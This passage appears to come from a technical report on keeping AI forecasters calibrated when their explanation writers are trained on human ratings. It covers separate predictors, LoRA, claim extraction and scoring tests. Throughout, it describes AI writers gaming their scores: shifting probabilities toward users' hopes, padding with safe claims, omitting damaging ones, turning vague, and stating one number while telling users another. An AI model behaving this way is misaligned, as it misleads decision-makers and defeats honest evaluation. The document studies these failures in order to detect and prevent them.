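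*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found the same mixture in a newer model. Training on correct answers raised the model's average confidence on competition mathematics from about 0.88 to over 0.98. ECE across five mathematics tests fell from 0.311 to 0.248, but only because accuracy rose from 49% to 60%. A separate measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Its exact values are doubtful, because under the paper's own formula it can't exceed ECE, but the rise in confidence is clear.

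Even a proper score can produce overconfidence if the training algorithm rescales it. GRPO, a common algorithm that compares several responses to the same question, normally divides each reward by the spread of rewards within the group. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) shows that this division makes probability forecasts overconfident. The same effect probably explains the extreme forecasts in Turtel and colleagues' early training runs.

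*AlphaBet* (2026) gives the general reason. Unless the spread of rewards is the same for every outcome, dividing by it changes which report scores best. With the Brier score and reports clustered around p, the spread is roughly proportional to 1 − p if the event happens and to p if it doesn't. The best report then has odds of

(true odds) × p / (1 − p).

If the true probability is 0.70 and the model reports 0.70, the best report becomes 0.845. Once the model reports 0.845, the best report becomes 0.927, and it keeps rising towards 1. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* found that forecasts stayed calibrated when the algorithm skipped the division, and *AlphaBet* also skips it.

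Measuring the probabilities separately for the hopeful and doubtful groups helps distinguish these causes. Overconfidence from correctness rewards or from GRPO pushes both groups' probabilities towards 0 or 1, while approval training that rewards agreement pushes the two groups' probabilities apart.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | Memory and computing power for two models | The writer states a number of its own, or developers choose the predictor by ratings |
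| Frozen predictor with an add-on for prose | A second run of the same model and a little extra memory | The add-on stays active during prediction |
| Scored questions mixed into approval training | A steady supply of resolved questions with user opinions attached | Ratings still move the probability slightly |
| Drift penalty | A frozen copy for comparison | The penalty barely registers a change in one number |
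| Later recalibration | Several hundred or more resolved questions | A single correction misses errors that cancel between stances |
| Calibration reward | Reinforcement learning on resolved questions | Accuracy may fall, and later approval training may undo the benefit |

Using separate weights for the predictor and the writer is the safest choice, because training the writer then cannot directly change the predictor. Damani and colleagues found some benefit to sharing weights. Their model, which produced an answer and a confidence level together, was slightly better calibrated on unfamiliar questions than a pair of models in which one only judged the other's answers. They suggest that the two tasks benefit from the same internal representations. But both tasks had correct answers to learn from, so the finding may not apply when a forecast shares weights with prose trained on ratings.

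A builder who can't afford two models can freeze the predictor and train a small add-on for writing explanations. The best-known method, LoRA, leaves each large matrix of weights unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a thin matrix with 16 columns and another with 16 rows together contain 0.8% as many numbers. The add-on is turned off when the model computes the probability and on when it writes the explanation.

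Using LoRA without switching the add-on off may not be enough. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* found that such methods reduced the damage from instruction tuning, but the remaining damage could still include a shift toward what the user hopes. Switching the add-on off leaves the predictor's weights exactly as they were before approval training.

The predictor also needs its own prompt, because even a frozen predictor could give distorted probabilities if instructed to "be warm and encouraging". In the preprint of the warmth study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim and colleagues instructed two models to be warm without changing any weights. Errors still increased, though less consistently than after training. When users stated false beliefs, the increase was as much as 14 percentage points for one model.

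Finally, ordinary code should insert the predictor's number into the text. A writer that generates the number itself might turn 38% into "around 40%" for a hopeful manager and "barely a third" for a doubtful one.

### Using a separate translator

Research on prover-verifier games supports separating the two jobs. In these games, one model, the prover, writes solutions to problems, and a weaker model, the verifier, learns to distinguish correct solutions from convincing wrong ones. The aim is to produce solutions that less capable readers can check. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a model trained to be both correct and easy to check solved 60% of school mathematics problems, while a model trained only to be correct solved 80%.

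Kim and Lee instead trained a solver only to get the right answer, froze it, and trained a separate translator to rewrite its solutions. The translator lost reward if it changed the solver's answer. On 1,024 test problems, it kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, and accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone. A single model trained for both goals was only 22.3% accurate. Kim and Lee caution that the single model could not reason before writing its solution, which may account for part of the gap.

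A forecasting product could use the same arrangement, with the predictor as the solver and the explanation writer as the translator. This would protect the probability, but the explanation could still be one-sided. For example, a translator could correctly report 38% while describing only the four clinics where the scheduling system succeeded. The verifier also learns from an answer key, which unresolved forecasts don't have. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

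### Protecting a model with shared weights

Sometimes separation isn't possible. For instance, the builder may be using a commercial model that its developer has already tuned on ratings.

A builder who controls the training could alternate between rated explanations and resolved questions scored with the Brier score. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory suggests this should help because, if the probabilities are 0.4 too high in log-odds for hopeful users, lowering them is an easy way to improve the score. But the scored questions have to include users' opinions, or this error will never affect the score.

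Mixing also can't remove the distortion completely. Near the true probability, a small error costs almost nothing. For a true probability of 0.30, a shift of d in log-odds adds about (0.21 × d)² to the Brier score, while the rating might rise in direct proportion to d. Suppose each unit of log-odds adds 0.1 points to the rating, and training counts the Brier score ten times as heavily as the rating. The total reward is highest when

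d = 0.1 / (2 × 10 × 0.21²) ≈ 0.11,

which turns 0.30 into 0.32. Doubling the weight on the Brier score would halve the shift but not eliminate it.

Xiao and colleagues instead tried repairing the model's calibration after preference training, by training it further on questions with known answers in the relevant subject. In one version of the method, they also grouped questions by the model's confidence and trained its confidence towards its actual accuracy in each group. Across several models, this reduced ECE from 0.14–0.20 to 0.02–0.07. They warn that raising accuracy beyond a certain point made perfect calibration impossible.

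The drift penalty in ordinary approval training offers the probabilities little protection. It covers the whole response, and changing 0.30 to 0.39 adds only 0.018 to the drift. With the multiplier of 0.25 from the clinic example, the penalty is less than 0.005 rating points. A penalty on the probability itself would work better. The developer could keep a frozen copy of the predictor and penalize any difference between its log-odds and those of the version being trained, on questions with hopeful and doubtful opinions attached. This doesn't require known outcomes, but it preserves any errors the original predictor had.

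Recalibration adjusts a model's probabilities without changing the model. For example, if statements given 80% come true 65% of the time, the product displays 65% instead. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) fitted corrections on samples of 1,000 examples. For GPT-5-mini's ratings of humour, one standard method cut ECE from 0.329 to 0.031. The Brier score improved only from 0.337 to 0.235, not much better than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would score. Recalibration made the stated confidence more accurate but couldn't add information the model lacked.

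Sahoo also tried recalibration, fitting a correction on 200 questions and testing it on 800. The sycophantically trained model's ECE fell from 0.107 to 0.042. The version tuned on correct answers reached 0.037, and Sahoo interprets the remaining gap between the two as lasting damage. However, the original model ended at 0.060, worse than both, so the gap is weak evidence of damage.

*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses a model's pre-trained version as a reference for correcting its post-trained version. This requires access to the pre-trained version, which commercial developers rarely provide.

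An ordinary correction would not help the toy model, because events it forecasts at 0.39 happen about 39% of the time overall. The builder would need separate corrections for hopeful and doubtful users, and would have to know which group each user belonged to.

The last remedy in the table makes calibration part of the reward. Damani and colleagues gave their model 1 point for a correct answer and subtracted the squared error of its stated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model reports p, the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With the log score, a 50% answer would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which would earn 0. A predictor that only judges a fixed statement doesn't have this problem, because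 it can't swap the statement for an easier one.

This reward brought ECE down to 0.03 on familiar questions and 0.21 on unfamiliar ones, and left accuracy about the same. A separate model trained to judge the answers did nearly as well, at 0.07 and 0.24, but required running two large models. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* reports that such judges, especially small ones, did better when they could read the first model's reasoning about its uncertainty.

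Ma and colleagues found that the combined reward lowered accuracy in mathematics by one to four percentage points, depending on how they prompted the comparison model. They prove that in an overconfident model, updates that improve accuracy conflict with updates that improve calibration. They instead rewarded the reasoning only for correctness and the stated confidence only for calibration. Without this separation, ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.258 and accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3%.

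A developer could similarly apply ratings only to the words of an explanation and the Brier score only to the number. Ratings would then no longer directly reward a flattering number. But the same weights would still produce both the words and the number, so the interference seen in the toy model could still occur.

### A before-and-after test

Whichever remedy a builder chooses, they should test the predictor before and after each round of training on explanations. The test should use resolved questions whose outcomes neither version could have learned in training. The tester puts each question to both versions with no opinion, with a hopeful remark and with a doubtful remark, keeping the evidence the same. For each question, the tester subtracts the old version's Brier score from the new version's.

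If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.05, their average over 1,000 questions has a standard error of 0.05 / √1,000 ≈ 0.0016. The test then has an 80% chance of detecting an average change of about 0.0045 at the usual 5% significance level. For comparison, training on outcomes improved Turtel and colleagues' forecaster by 0.025. The test can be this precise because both versions are scored on the same questions, so much of the luck in the outcomes cancels out. Several questions about the same event provide less information than the same number of independent questions, so the tester should use questions about many different events.

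The standard deviation of the differences depends on how far the probabilities moved. In the toy example it is about 0.08, so a test with 1,000 questions could detect an average change of about 0.007. The change in the example is almost exactly that size, so a smaller test would probably miss it.

Comparing the probabilities when users state opposite opinions is much more sensitive and doesn't require outcomes. In the toy example, the hopeful and doubtful versions of a question differ by 0.8 in log-odds. Even if that gap varied between questions with a standard deviation of 0.2, fifty questions would be enough to estimate its average to within about 0.06. The tester should compare the gap before and after training, because the original predictor may have given users' opinions some weight for good reasons. If the gap grows after training on ratings of explanations, it is hard to see what evidence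 could justify the change.

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the predictor is unchanged. Suppose the average Brier score rises by 0.001 over 1,000 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.002 to 0.004. The builder can rule out that the score worsened by 0.005, but not that it worsened by 0.003. Reliably detecting a change of 0.001 would take nearly 20,000 questions.

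A frozen predictor is easier to check because, given the same inputs, it should return the same probabilities before and after the writer's training, apart from ordinary variation between calls. A larger difference means that something else has changed, such as a prompt, or that the add-on was active when the predictor answered.

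## Splitting an explanation into claims that outcomes can settle

Freezing the predictor keeps human ratings from changing its probabilities, but the explanations that accompany those probabilities still aren't scored against outcomes. A builder can score part of an explanation this way, because most explanations contain statements that will turn out true or false. If the explanation writer attaches a probability to each of these statements, a proper scoring rule can score them just as it scores the main forecast.

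Researchers have developed most of the steps for other purposes and have tended to avoid long explanations. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a forecaster to give short answers and left out long-form forecasts because it was unclear how to grade them. The survey of AI forecasting by Xu and colleagues excludes commentary without a scorable forecast.

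### From prose to scored claims

For the clinic's 38% forecast, an explanation writer might produce these five sentences in December 2026:

> Of twelve similar clinics that installed this kind of system, four cut missed appointments by at least 10%. At least 60% of your patients will probably sign up for text reminders by the end of March. If they do, missed appointments should fall noticeably by the summer; otherwise, you will probably see little change. Reminders mainly work by prompting people to cancel early, and the supplier will almost certainly still be in business at the end of 2027. Overall, the system is a sensible investment.

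A tester first extracts the sub-claims, which are single statements that could be true or false on their own. This text has seven, because the third and fourth sentences contain two each. Each sub-claim has to make sense without the rest of the text, so "if they do" becomes "if at least 60% of the clinic's patients sign up for text reminders by 31 March 2027".

The tester then sorts the sub-claims by what could settle them. The first sentence states a fact that existing records can settle. The claims about sign-ups and the supplier are about dated future events, so the tester has to wait for them. The third sentence contains two conditional claims. The statement about how reminders work is a causal claim, and "a sensible investment" is a value judgement, which no outcome can settle. If the writer meant something narrower, such as that the system will save more than it costs by the end of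 2028, the explanation should contain that claim instead.

Each sub-claim then needs resolution criteria, which specify how to decide whether it came true. Chandak and colleagues give every question a source of truth, a date and an accepted form of answer. For "fall noticeably by the summer", the source could be the clinic's booking records, and the date could be 1 July 2027. The answer would be yes if the missed-appointment rate for April to June was at least 5% lower than in the same months of 2026. The writer never mentioned 5%, and a threshold of 1% would have been much easier to meet. A component separate from the writer should therefore choose the criteria and fix them before anyone knows the outcomes.

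The writer should supply the probabilities. If the predictor supplied them, the scores would measure the predictor again, and if another model guessed them from words like "probably", its guesses would add error. The reader should see either the numbers or phrases assigned to them by a fixed rule. Otherwise a writer could record 0.55 for the tester while telling the manager that success is almost certain.

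The tester stores all this when the explanation is published and scores each sub-claim once its outcome is known. These are the results in this invented case.

| Sub-claim and criterion | Type | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four of twelve similar clinics cut missed appointments by at least 10% | Checkable fact | 0.95 | True | 0.0025 |
| At least 60% of patients sign up by 31 March 2027 | Dated event | 0.70 | True | 0.09 |
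| If they do, the April–June rate is at least 5% lower than in 2026 | Conditional | 0.60 | False | 0.36 |
| If they don't, the April–June rate is not at least 5% lower | Conditional | 0.75 | Condition didn't occur | None |
| Reminders work by prompting early cancellation (proxy: a larger share of patients cancel at least a day ahead in April–June than in 2026) | Causal | 0.80 | Proxy true | 0.04 |
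| The supplier is in business on 31 December 2027 | Dated event | 0.99 | True | 0.0001 |
| The system is a sensible investment | Value judgement | None | None | None |

Five of the seven sub-claims, or 71%, received a score. The tester should report this share too, since a good score on a small part of an explanation is weak evidence about the rest. The average Brier score is 0.099, which looks very good compared with the 0.25 someone would get by always answering 50%.

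### Why a plain average rewards padding

The average is low partly because of the claim about the supplier. A claim with a true probability of 0.99 has an expected penalty of only 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. If the writer had added ten more claims like it and all had come true, the average would have fallen from 0.099 to 0.033, and the manager would have learned nothing useful from them.

Comparing each claim with a baseline removes most of this reward. The baseline is a simple forecast b that anyone could make, such as how often similar events have happened. A claim's improvement on the baseline is

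(b − y)² − (p − y)².

If p is the true probability and b is the base rate, the improvement averages (p − b)², so a writer that only repeats the base rate scores zero. If 98% of similar suppliers survive the year, correctly giving this one a 0.99 chance of surviving scores 0.0001 on average.

The baseline has to suit the kind of claim. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 forecasting questions, mostly from news articles, and 71% resolved to no. Someone who knew only that rate could give every question a 29% chance of yes and get a Brier score of 0.206. But questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within about three months almost always resolved to no, so a writer could easily beat the general 29% baseline by predicting that official plans will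 be late.

Claims also differ in how much the conclusion depends on them. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, measure this with the value of information, which is the expected fall in uncertainty about the main question once the sub-claim is settled. They measure uncertainty in bits, as H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 at p = 0.5 and 0 at certainty. The value of information is

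H(p) − q × H(p₁) − (1 − q) × H(p₀),

where p is the main probability, q is the probability of the sub-claim, and p₁ and p₀ are what the main probability would become if the sub-claim proved true or false. Suppose the predictor also gives the sign-up claim 0.70, and would move the main forecast from 38% to 44% if enough patients signed up and to 24% if they didn't. The value is 0.9580 − 0.7 × 0.9896 − 0.3 × 0.7950 ≈ 0.027 bits. The tester can use these values as weights.

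| Scored sub-claim | Baseline | Improvement | Weight (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results at the twelve clinics | 0.90 | +0.0075 | 0.006 |
| Sign-ups | 0.50 | +0.16 | 0.027 |
| Fall by June, given enough sign-ups | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.118 |
| Earlier cancellations | 0.70 | +0.05 | 0.005 |
| Supplier survives | 0.98 | +0.0003 | 0.003 |

The plain average of the improvements is about +0.004, but the weighted average is −0.12 because the writer did well on claims that hardly mattered and badly on the one that mattered most. A single explanation is weak evidence, though, because claims given a 60% probability should turn out false 40% of the time.

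### Who should decide which claims matter?

A writer that set its own weights could give the highest ones to its safest claims. Even without that incentive, language models are poor at judging which claims matter most. *CruxBench* had eight models each propose a sub-question for 293 Polymarket questions, then measured how far the main question's market price moved when the sub-question was settled. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a random moment and 0.129 for the best moment in hindsight. Newer models may do better, since scores rose with general ability.

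In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had models forecast 59 basketball games and 15 Metaculus events many times each. They looked for cruxes, meaning sub-questions on which a model's forecasts disagreed and whose answers could have changed the conclusion. When a model had to name the cruxes in advance, its list matched the real ones less often than a random reshuffling of the same items would have. Extracting cruxes from one finished forecast worked better but missed many, so they recommend comparing many forecasts. This comparison still misses decisive sub-questions if every forecast assumes the same answer to them.

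The predictor is a better source of weights because it can estimate the main question's probability both if each sub-claim is true and if it is false. Those estimates could still be wrong, since good calibration on ordinary questions doesn't guarantee good conditional probabilities. Dai and colleagues report only averages for each model because they had no principled way to estimate the value of a single sub-question.

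People can also find informative sub-questions, with some effort. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three highly skilled forecasters about whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers asked which plausible earlier events would most change the interviewees' estimates, and arranged the answers as trees in which later questions are conditional on the answers to earlier ones. The clinic's explanation is a small tree of this kind. Its forecast starts at 38%, rises to 44% if enough patients sign up, and then moves to 60% or 20% depending on the April–June rate.

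The interviews produced 75 questions, and eight skilled forecasters estimated how much each answer would change their minds. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting sites. The sample was small. The method also took a lot of labour, so it suits a product that answers many questions of one type and can reuse the same tree.

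### Conditional and causal claims

The tester scores a conditional claim only if its condition occurs, because otherwise no record can show whether the predicted result would have followed. In formal logic, "if A, then B" usually counts as true whenever A is false, but a tester who followed that rule would reward untested claims. For example, "If the clinic doubles its staff, missed appointments will halve" would count as true nearly every year, since clinics rarely double their staff.

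Leaving out the untested cases keeps the score proper. If the condition has probability a, and the result follows it with probability c, the average penalty for reporting r is

a × [c(1 − c) + (r − c)²].

This is lowest at r = c, whatever a is. But if a is 0.05, the claim gets a score only one time in twenty, so a writer risks little by making careless claims about unlikely conditions.

Pairing the claims helps because one half of each pair always gets a score, as with the two halves of the explanation's third sentence. Metaculus offers conditional pairs, which ask for one forecast if an event happens and another if it doesn't. In an example from *Metaculus introduces new conditional pair forecast questions*, forecasters estimate Alphabet's chance of decline if Bing reaches 5% of the search market and if it doesn't.

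A conditional forecast can be accurate without being useful for a decision. Suppose the explanation said, "If you renew the contract, missed appointments will probably keep falling." Managers tend to renew when a system is already working, so missed appointments may keep falling at most clinics that renew, even if renewing has no effect. Bosse and colleagues name conditional questions about policies as a promising extension of their system, but haven't tested them.

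Testing a causal claim, such as the causal reading of the manager's question, usually takes a randomized experiment. Without one, the tester needs a proxy, an observable event that is more likely if the claim is true. In the clinic example, the proxy is a rise in early cancellations. Suppose the claim that reminders work by prompting people to cancel starts at 75%, and a rise has a 90% chance if the claim is true and a 50% chance if it is false. The overall chance of a rise is then 80%, and seeing one raises the probability of the causal claim only to 84%. A good score on the proxy is therefore modest evidence that the writer was right about the cause.

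### How reliable are the tools?

Automatic claim extraction comes from fact-checking. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes the early systems. FActScore (2023) split biographies into statements that each contained one piece of information. SAFE (2024) handled other topics, replaced vague references and removed irrelevant claims. VeriScore (2024) extracted only claims that evidence could verify.

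Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) introduced a newer extractor, Claimify, in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*. It removes unverifiable material, sets aside any sentence that is still ambiguous in context, and splits the rest into claims. They compared it with three other extractors on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, using the same language model for all four. That model, given a different prompt, also did most of the grading, and the researchers checked samples by hand.

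| Extractor | Claims that follow from the text | Verifiable details captured | Claims that kept enough context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 80.6% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 78.4% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 78.2% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 78.3% |

About a fifth of the claims lost context that could change the verdict or the evidence behind it. For instance, "John Smith supports government regulations" leaves out that Smith was talking about electric vehicles, and a fact-checker might reject it because Smith opposes regulation in other areas. The same error in the clinic's explanation would turn "if enough patients sign up, the rate will fall" into "the rate will fall". VeriScore missed 44% of the verifiable details, so those details couldn't count against the writer.

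Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. A tester should therefore fix one list before any outcomes are known. The researchers also had two people check 300 of the verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected, so a person should review a rejected claim before it counts against a writer. Using Wikipedia articles as evidence instead of web searches lowered the share of accepted claims by about twenty percentage points. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes FastFact-Bench, a set of 400 long answers for testing an extractor, with human corrections of both the extracted claims and the verdicts.

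These tools check existing facts, so their error rates may not apply to forecasts and conditional claims. Work on automatic question writing is more relevant to those. *Paper-to-Forecast* (Hillebrandt, 2026) turns the prose of research papers into yes/no forecasting questions through a 13-stage pipeline. Chandak and colleagues generated about 745,000 questions from 248,000 news articles and kept 7% of the questions. Their checks rejected 60% at the first stage, most often because the article didn't clearly settle the question. Over 40% of the questions selected after that gave away the answer. This happens because the questions are written after the event, so a tester who fixes the criteria in advance avoids it but would still have to deal with ambiguity.

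Bosse and colleagues used a stricter series of checks and estimated that about 4% of their questions were impossible to settle properly, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. Their automatic resolver, which searches the web for the outcome, made four errors on 100 questions that an expert checked. It gave two wrong answers and answered two questions it should have thrown out. It had particular trouble confirming that an obscure event had not happened. Human checking took an average of 13 minutes a question, and at that rate the clinic's five scored claims would take over an hour. The extra forecasts may justify some of that time, because forecasting three to five sub-questions first improved the Brier score on the main question from 0.141 to 0.132.

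Even rare resolver errors distort the scores of near-certain claims. If the resolver reverses 2% of outcomes, a claim reported at its true probability of 0.99 receives an average penalty of 0.029 instead of 0.0099. Resolver errors then account for most of the penalty, and a writer trained on these scores would learn to report 0.97.

Question writers also have biases. Chandak and colleagues note that forecasting sites feature too much US politics, and that each covers some subjects disproportionately, such as cryptocurrency on Polymarket. Small differences in wording can also change how a question resolves. When two models in *CruxBench* wrote closely similar sub-questions with numerical thresholds, the thresholds differed 84% of the time. Among all closely similar pairs, 24% resolved differently. The choice of criterion can also decide whether a claim seems important. After the theft of the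 Louvre jewels, one model wrote a question about whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another wrote one about whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. The arrests moved the market by 0.135 bits, and the charges four days later moved it by 0.002.

### How an explanation can mislead when every claim is true

The one-sided explanation that describes only the four successful clinics could score almost perfectly. True statements can mislead language models. *MisleadQA* (2026) gave six models true information that didn't apply to the question, and they chose the wrong answer it suggested on 29% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. Automatic checkers also often miss omissions. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) found that open models often overlooked what a news preview had left out because they failed to compare it with the full story.

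A writer can also improve the score by leaving out claims, because the weighted average improvement covers only the claims the writer makes. Without the claim about the April–June rate, the average would have been +0.11 instead of −0.12.

A coverage requirement corrects this. Before the writer starts, a separate component lists the sub-questions that matter, and the predictor gives each a weight. In Scientist AI, the Explainer's intermediate statements could supply the list. The types of omission in *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025), which include missing background, comparisons and risks, could help the builder check the list. The tester then divides by the list's total weight and counts each skipped question as no improvement. The clinic's writer would now score only +0.03 if it left out the April–June claim. An honest forecast improves on the baseline by (p − b)² on average, which is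 never negative, so a writer can't expect to gain by skipping a question.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar idea for facts, rewarding a model both for covering a checklist and for making true claims. Any such list can miss something important. To help catch omissions, a second writer argues from the same evidence that the forecast is too high or too low. A writer arguing that 38% is too high would almost certainly mention the eight unsuccessful clinics, and the builder could add any other new point to the list for later explanations.

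A writer may also learn to be vague. "Reminders could improve attendance" can't be wrong, so it can't lower a score that covers only settled claims. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), models rewarded for factual accuracy avoided errors by giving brief or uninformative answers. Rewarding them for making as many claims as before produced longer answers but more errors.

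Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, had an early model that answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" with one sentence about Wildes, an immigration attorney, and then many correct facts about immigration law. Their final reward for an answer with F correct claims out of T was

F / (T + 1) + λ ln(1 + F) + μJ,

where λ and μ set the weights, and J is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. On six tests, the trained model's claims were accurate 23 percentage points more often, and its answers contained 23% more correct facts.

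Amatya and colleagues didn't reproduce those gains, although they used only a tenth of the training. They also found that the reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims. Even the first term favours quantity, since one correct claim out of one earns 0.5 and fifty out of fifty earn 0.98. The last term could again reward human approval if ratings influenced the model that judges the answers. A fixed list of weighted questions avoids these problems, provided that vague answers count as no improvement and claims outside the list earn nothing. Dai and colleagues similarly give zero to sub-questions that nobody can settle.

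Long delays are harder to fix. A builder could store each explanation until its outcomes are known, as Han and colleagues do with next-day forecasts. But the clinic's main forecast won't be settled until early 2028, and the developer may have replaced the writer by then. The coverage list can include informative claims that will be settled sooner, as *Conditional Trees* did with events before 2030. But training the writer only on those would put less pressure on it to be careful about later events, and adding an opposing explanation wouldn't shorten the wait for outcomes.

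Scoring claims doesn't measure emphasis or tone. A writer could cover every question on the list but spend three vivid sentences on the successful clinics and half a sentence on the others, and a coverage requirement wouldn't detect this. An opposing explanation would give the failures more space, but the manager might then believe whichever writer was more persuasive. Neither remedy corrects a cheerful tone, because a cheerful sentence and a flat one can contain the same claim with the same probability.

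## Checking an explanation against the predictor's own probabilities

A sub-claim may take years to resolve, but the predictor can give it a probability immediately. A tester can therefore ask the predictor for the probability of each part of an explanation and compare the answers with what the explanation states or implies. This works even for causal claims and for conditional claims whose conditions never occur, and the tester can do it before any user sees the explanation.

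Suppose a battery company wants to start production at a new factory by the end of 2027, and the predictor gives this a probability of 0.30. The explanation writer produces this text:

> About one in five comparable factories has started production on time. This company has already raised all the money it needs, which greatly improves its chances. It will likely have a grid connection by June, and an on-time start depends heavily on that.

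### Four tests

Let y be the main statement and c a sub-claim. Q(c) is the predictor's probability that c is true, and Q(y | c) is its probability that y is true when the question adds that c is true. The symbol ¬c means that c is false.

The confidence test compares the wording of a sub-claim with Q(c), using a fixed rule for what each phrase means. If "likely" covers probabilities from 0.60 to 0.80 and the predictor gives the June grid connection only 0.40, the text overstates it by 0.20. For a phrase that covers the range from l to u, the error is

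max(l − Q(c), Q(c) − u, 0).

The relevance test checks whether a sub-claim matters in the way the text says. The tester calculates

Q(y | c) − Q(y),

which should be positive for a reason in favour and negative for a reason against. If the predictor gives an on-time start 0.60 with the June connection, the difference is +0.30, and the text is right that the connection matters. A claim that the factory will have a visitor centre might be true and leave the probability at 0.30, in which case it is padding.

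This formula doesn't work for established facts. If everyone knows that the company has raised its money, adding that fact to the question doesn't change the predicted probability, even if the money matters a great deal. Asking what would happen if the company had not raised it is also risky. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that when a condition has zero probability, any answer satisfies the training objective, so the predictor's answer may be arbitrary. A better test is to compare the predictor's answers with and without the fact in the material supplied with the question, but this works only if the predictor didn't also learn the fact in training.

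The coherence test checks that the parts give the whole:

Q(y) = Q(c) × Q(y | c) + Q(¬c) × Q(y | ¬c).

If the probability of an on-time start is 0.60 with the June connection and 0.10 without it, the predictor's 0.4 probability of the connection gives 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30, which matches the displayed 30%. But a careful reader who takes the explanation's "likely" to mean 0.70 could calculate 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45 and conclude that the chance is 45%.

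The completeness test asks whether the stated reasons account for the whole move from the base rate. Each reason multiplies the odds, p / (1 − p), by

k = Q(c | y) / Q(c | ¬y).

If 90% of the factories that start on time are fully funded at this stage, compared with 30% of the late ones, being fully funded triples the odds of starting on time. A base rate of 0.20 means odds of 0.25, and tripling them gives odds of 0.75, or a probability of 0.43. The predictor's probability of 0.30 means odds of about 0.43, so the explanation is missing something that multiplies the odds by 0.43 / 0.75 ≈ 0.57.

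The explanation omits the grid operator's long backlog of applications. Without that information, the predictor would have given the June connection a probability of about 0.66, and an on-time start 0.66 × 0.6 + 0.34 × 0.1 ≈ 0.43. Omitting the backlog made "likely" wrong and left the move from the base rate unexplained.

Multiplying the factors assumes that the reasons are independent, both among factories that start on time and among those that don't. Suppose the text also mentioned a supply contract with a carmaker, which on its own would triple the odds too. Multiplying by both factors gives odds of 2.25, or a probability of 0.69. But if banks lent the money because of the contract, the contract may multiply the odds by only 1.2 once the funding is known, which gives a probability of 0.47. The tester can avoid the assumption by giving the predictor the base rate and all the stated reasons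 together, and comparing its answer with 0.30.

The check can also miss omitted reasons whose effects cancel, so an explanation that leaves out one factor of 2 and another of 0.5 will look complete. The writer may be able to hide an omission by choosing the base rate. If one in eight factories in the same region started on time, tripling those odds gives a probability of 0.30, and the explanation seems complete without the backlog. A separate component should therefore choose the comparison group.

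*Forecast-Dojo* (2026), which provides environments for testing and training forecasting agents, includes a similar rule in its instructions, that agents should move away from the base rate only as far as the evidence justifies. The completeness test applies this rule to the published reasons, and is the test most likely to catch an explanation that is true but one-sided. The clinic explanation that described only the four successes would pass the confidence test, because every sentence in it was true. But a predictor given only those successes would probably return a probability well above 0.38.

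A looser check of whether the text and the number agree in direction would be of little use, because almost everything would pass. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that the reasons people gave for their forecasts in tournaments agreed with those forecasts in nearly all cases.

### Asking the predictor

The tester should ask the predictor each question in a fresh session that doesn't include the explanation. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that written rationales changed how plausible both people and language models rated answers to multiple-choice questions. If the predictor reads that the factory will "likely" have its connection by June, it may return more than 0.40, and the explanation would pass because it had changed the predictor's answer.

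The same predictor should answer every question. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) added up the probabilities that different language models gave for the separate outcomes of one event. The probabilities summed to 1.336 for which party would win the 2026 New York governor's race and 0.706 for how many health emergencies the World Health Organization would declare that year. Both sums should have been 1. A tester who took the main forecast from one model and the probabilities of the sub-claims from another could mistake disagreement between the models for a fault in the explanation.

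For seven sub-claims, the confidence, relevance and coherence tests need 22 probabilities. Asking for all of them in one request would be more efficient, and it made the model that Andrews and Sarkar tested almost perfectly coherent. But the 0.30 shown to the user came from a separate request. If the predictor makes its new answers fit each other, the tester learns little about whether they fit the 0.30.

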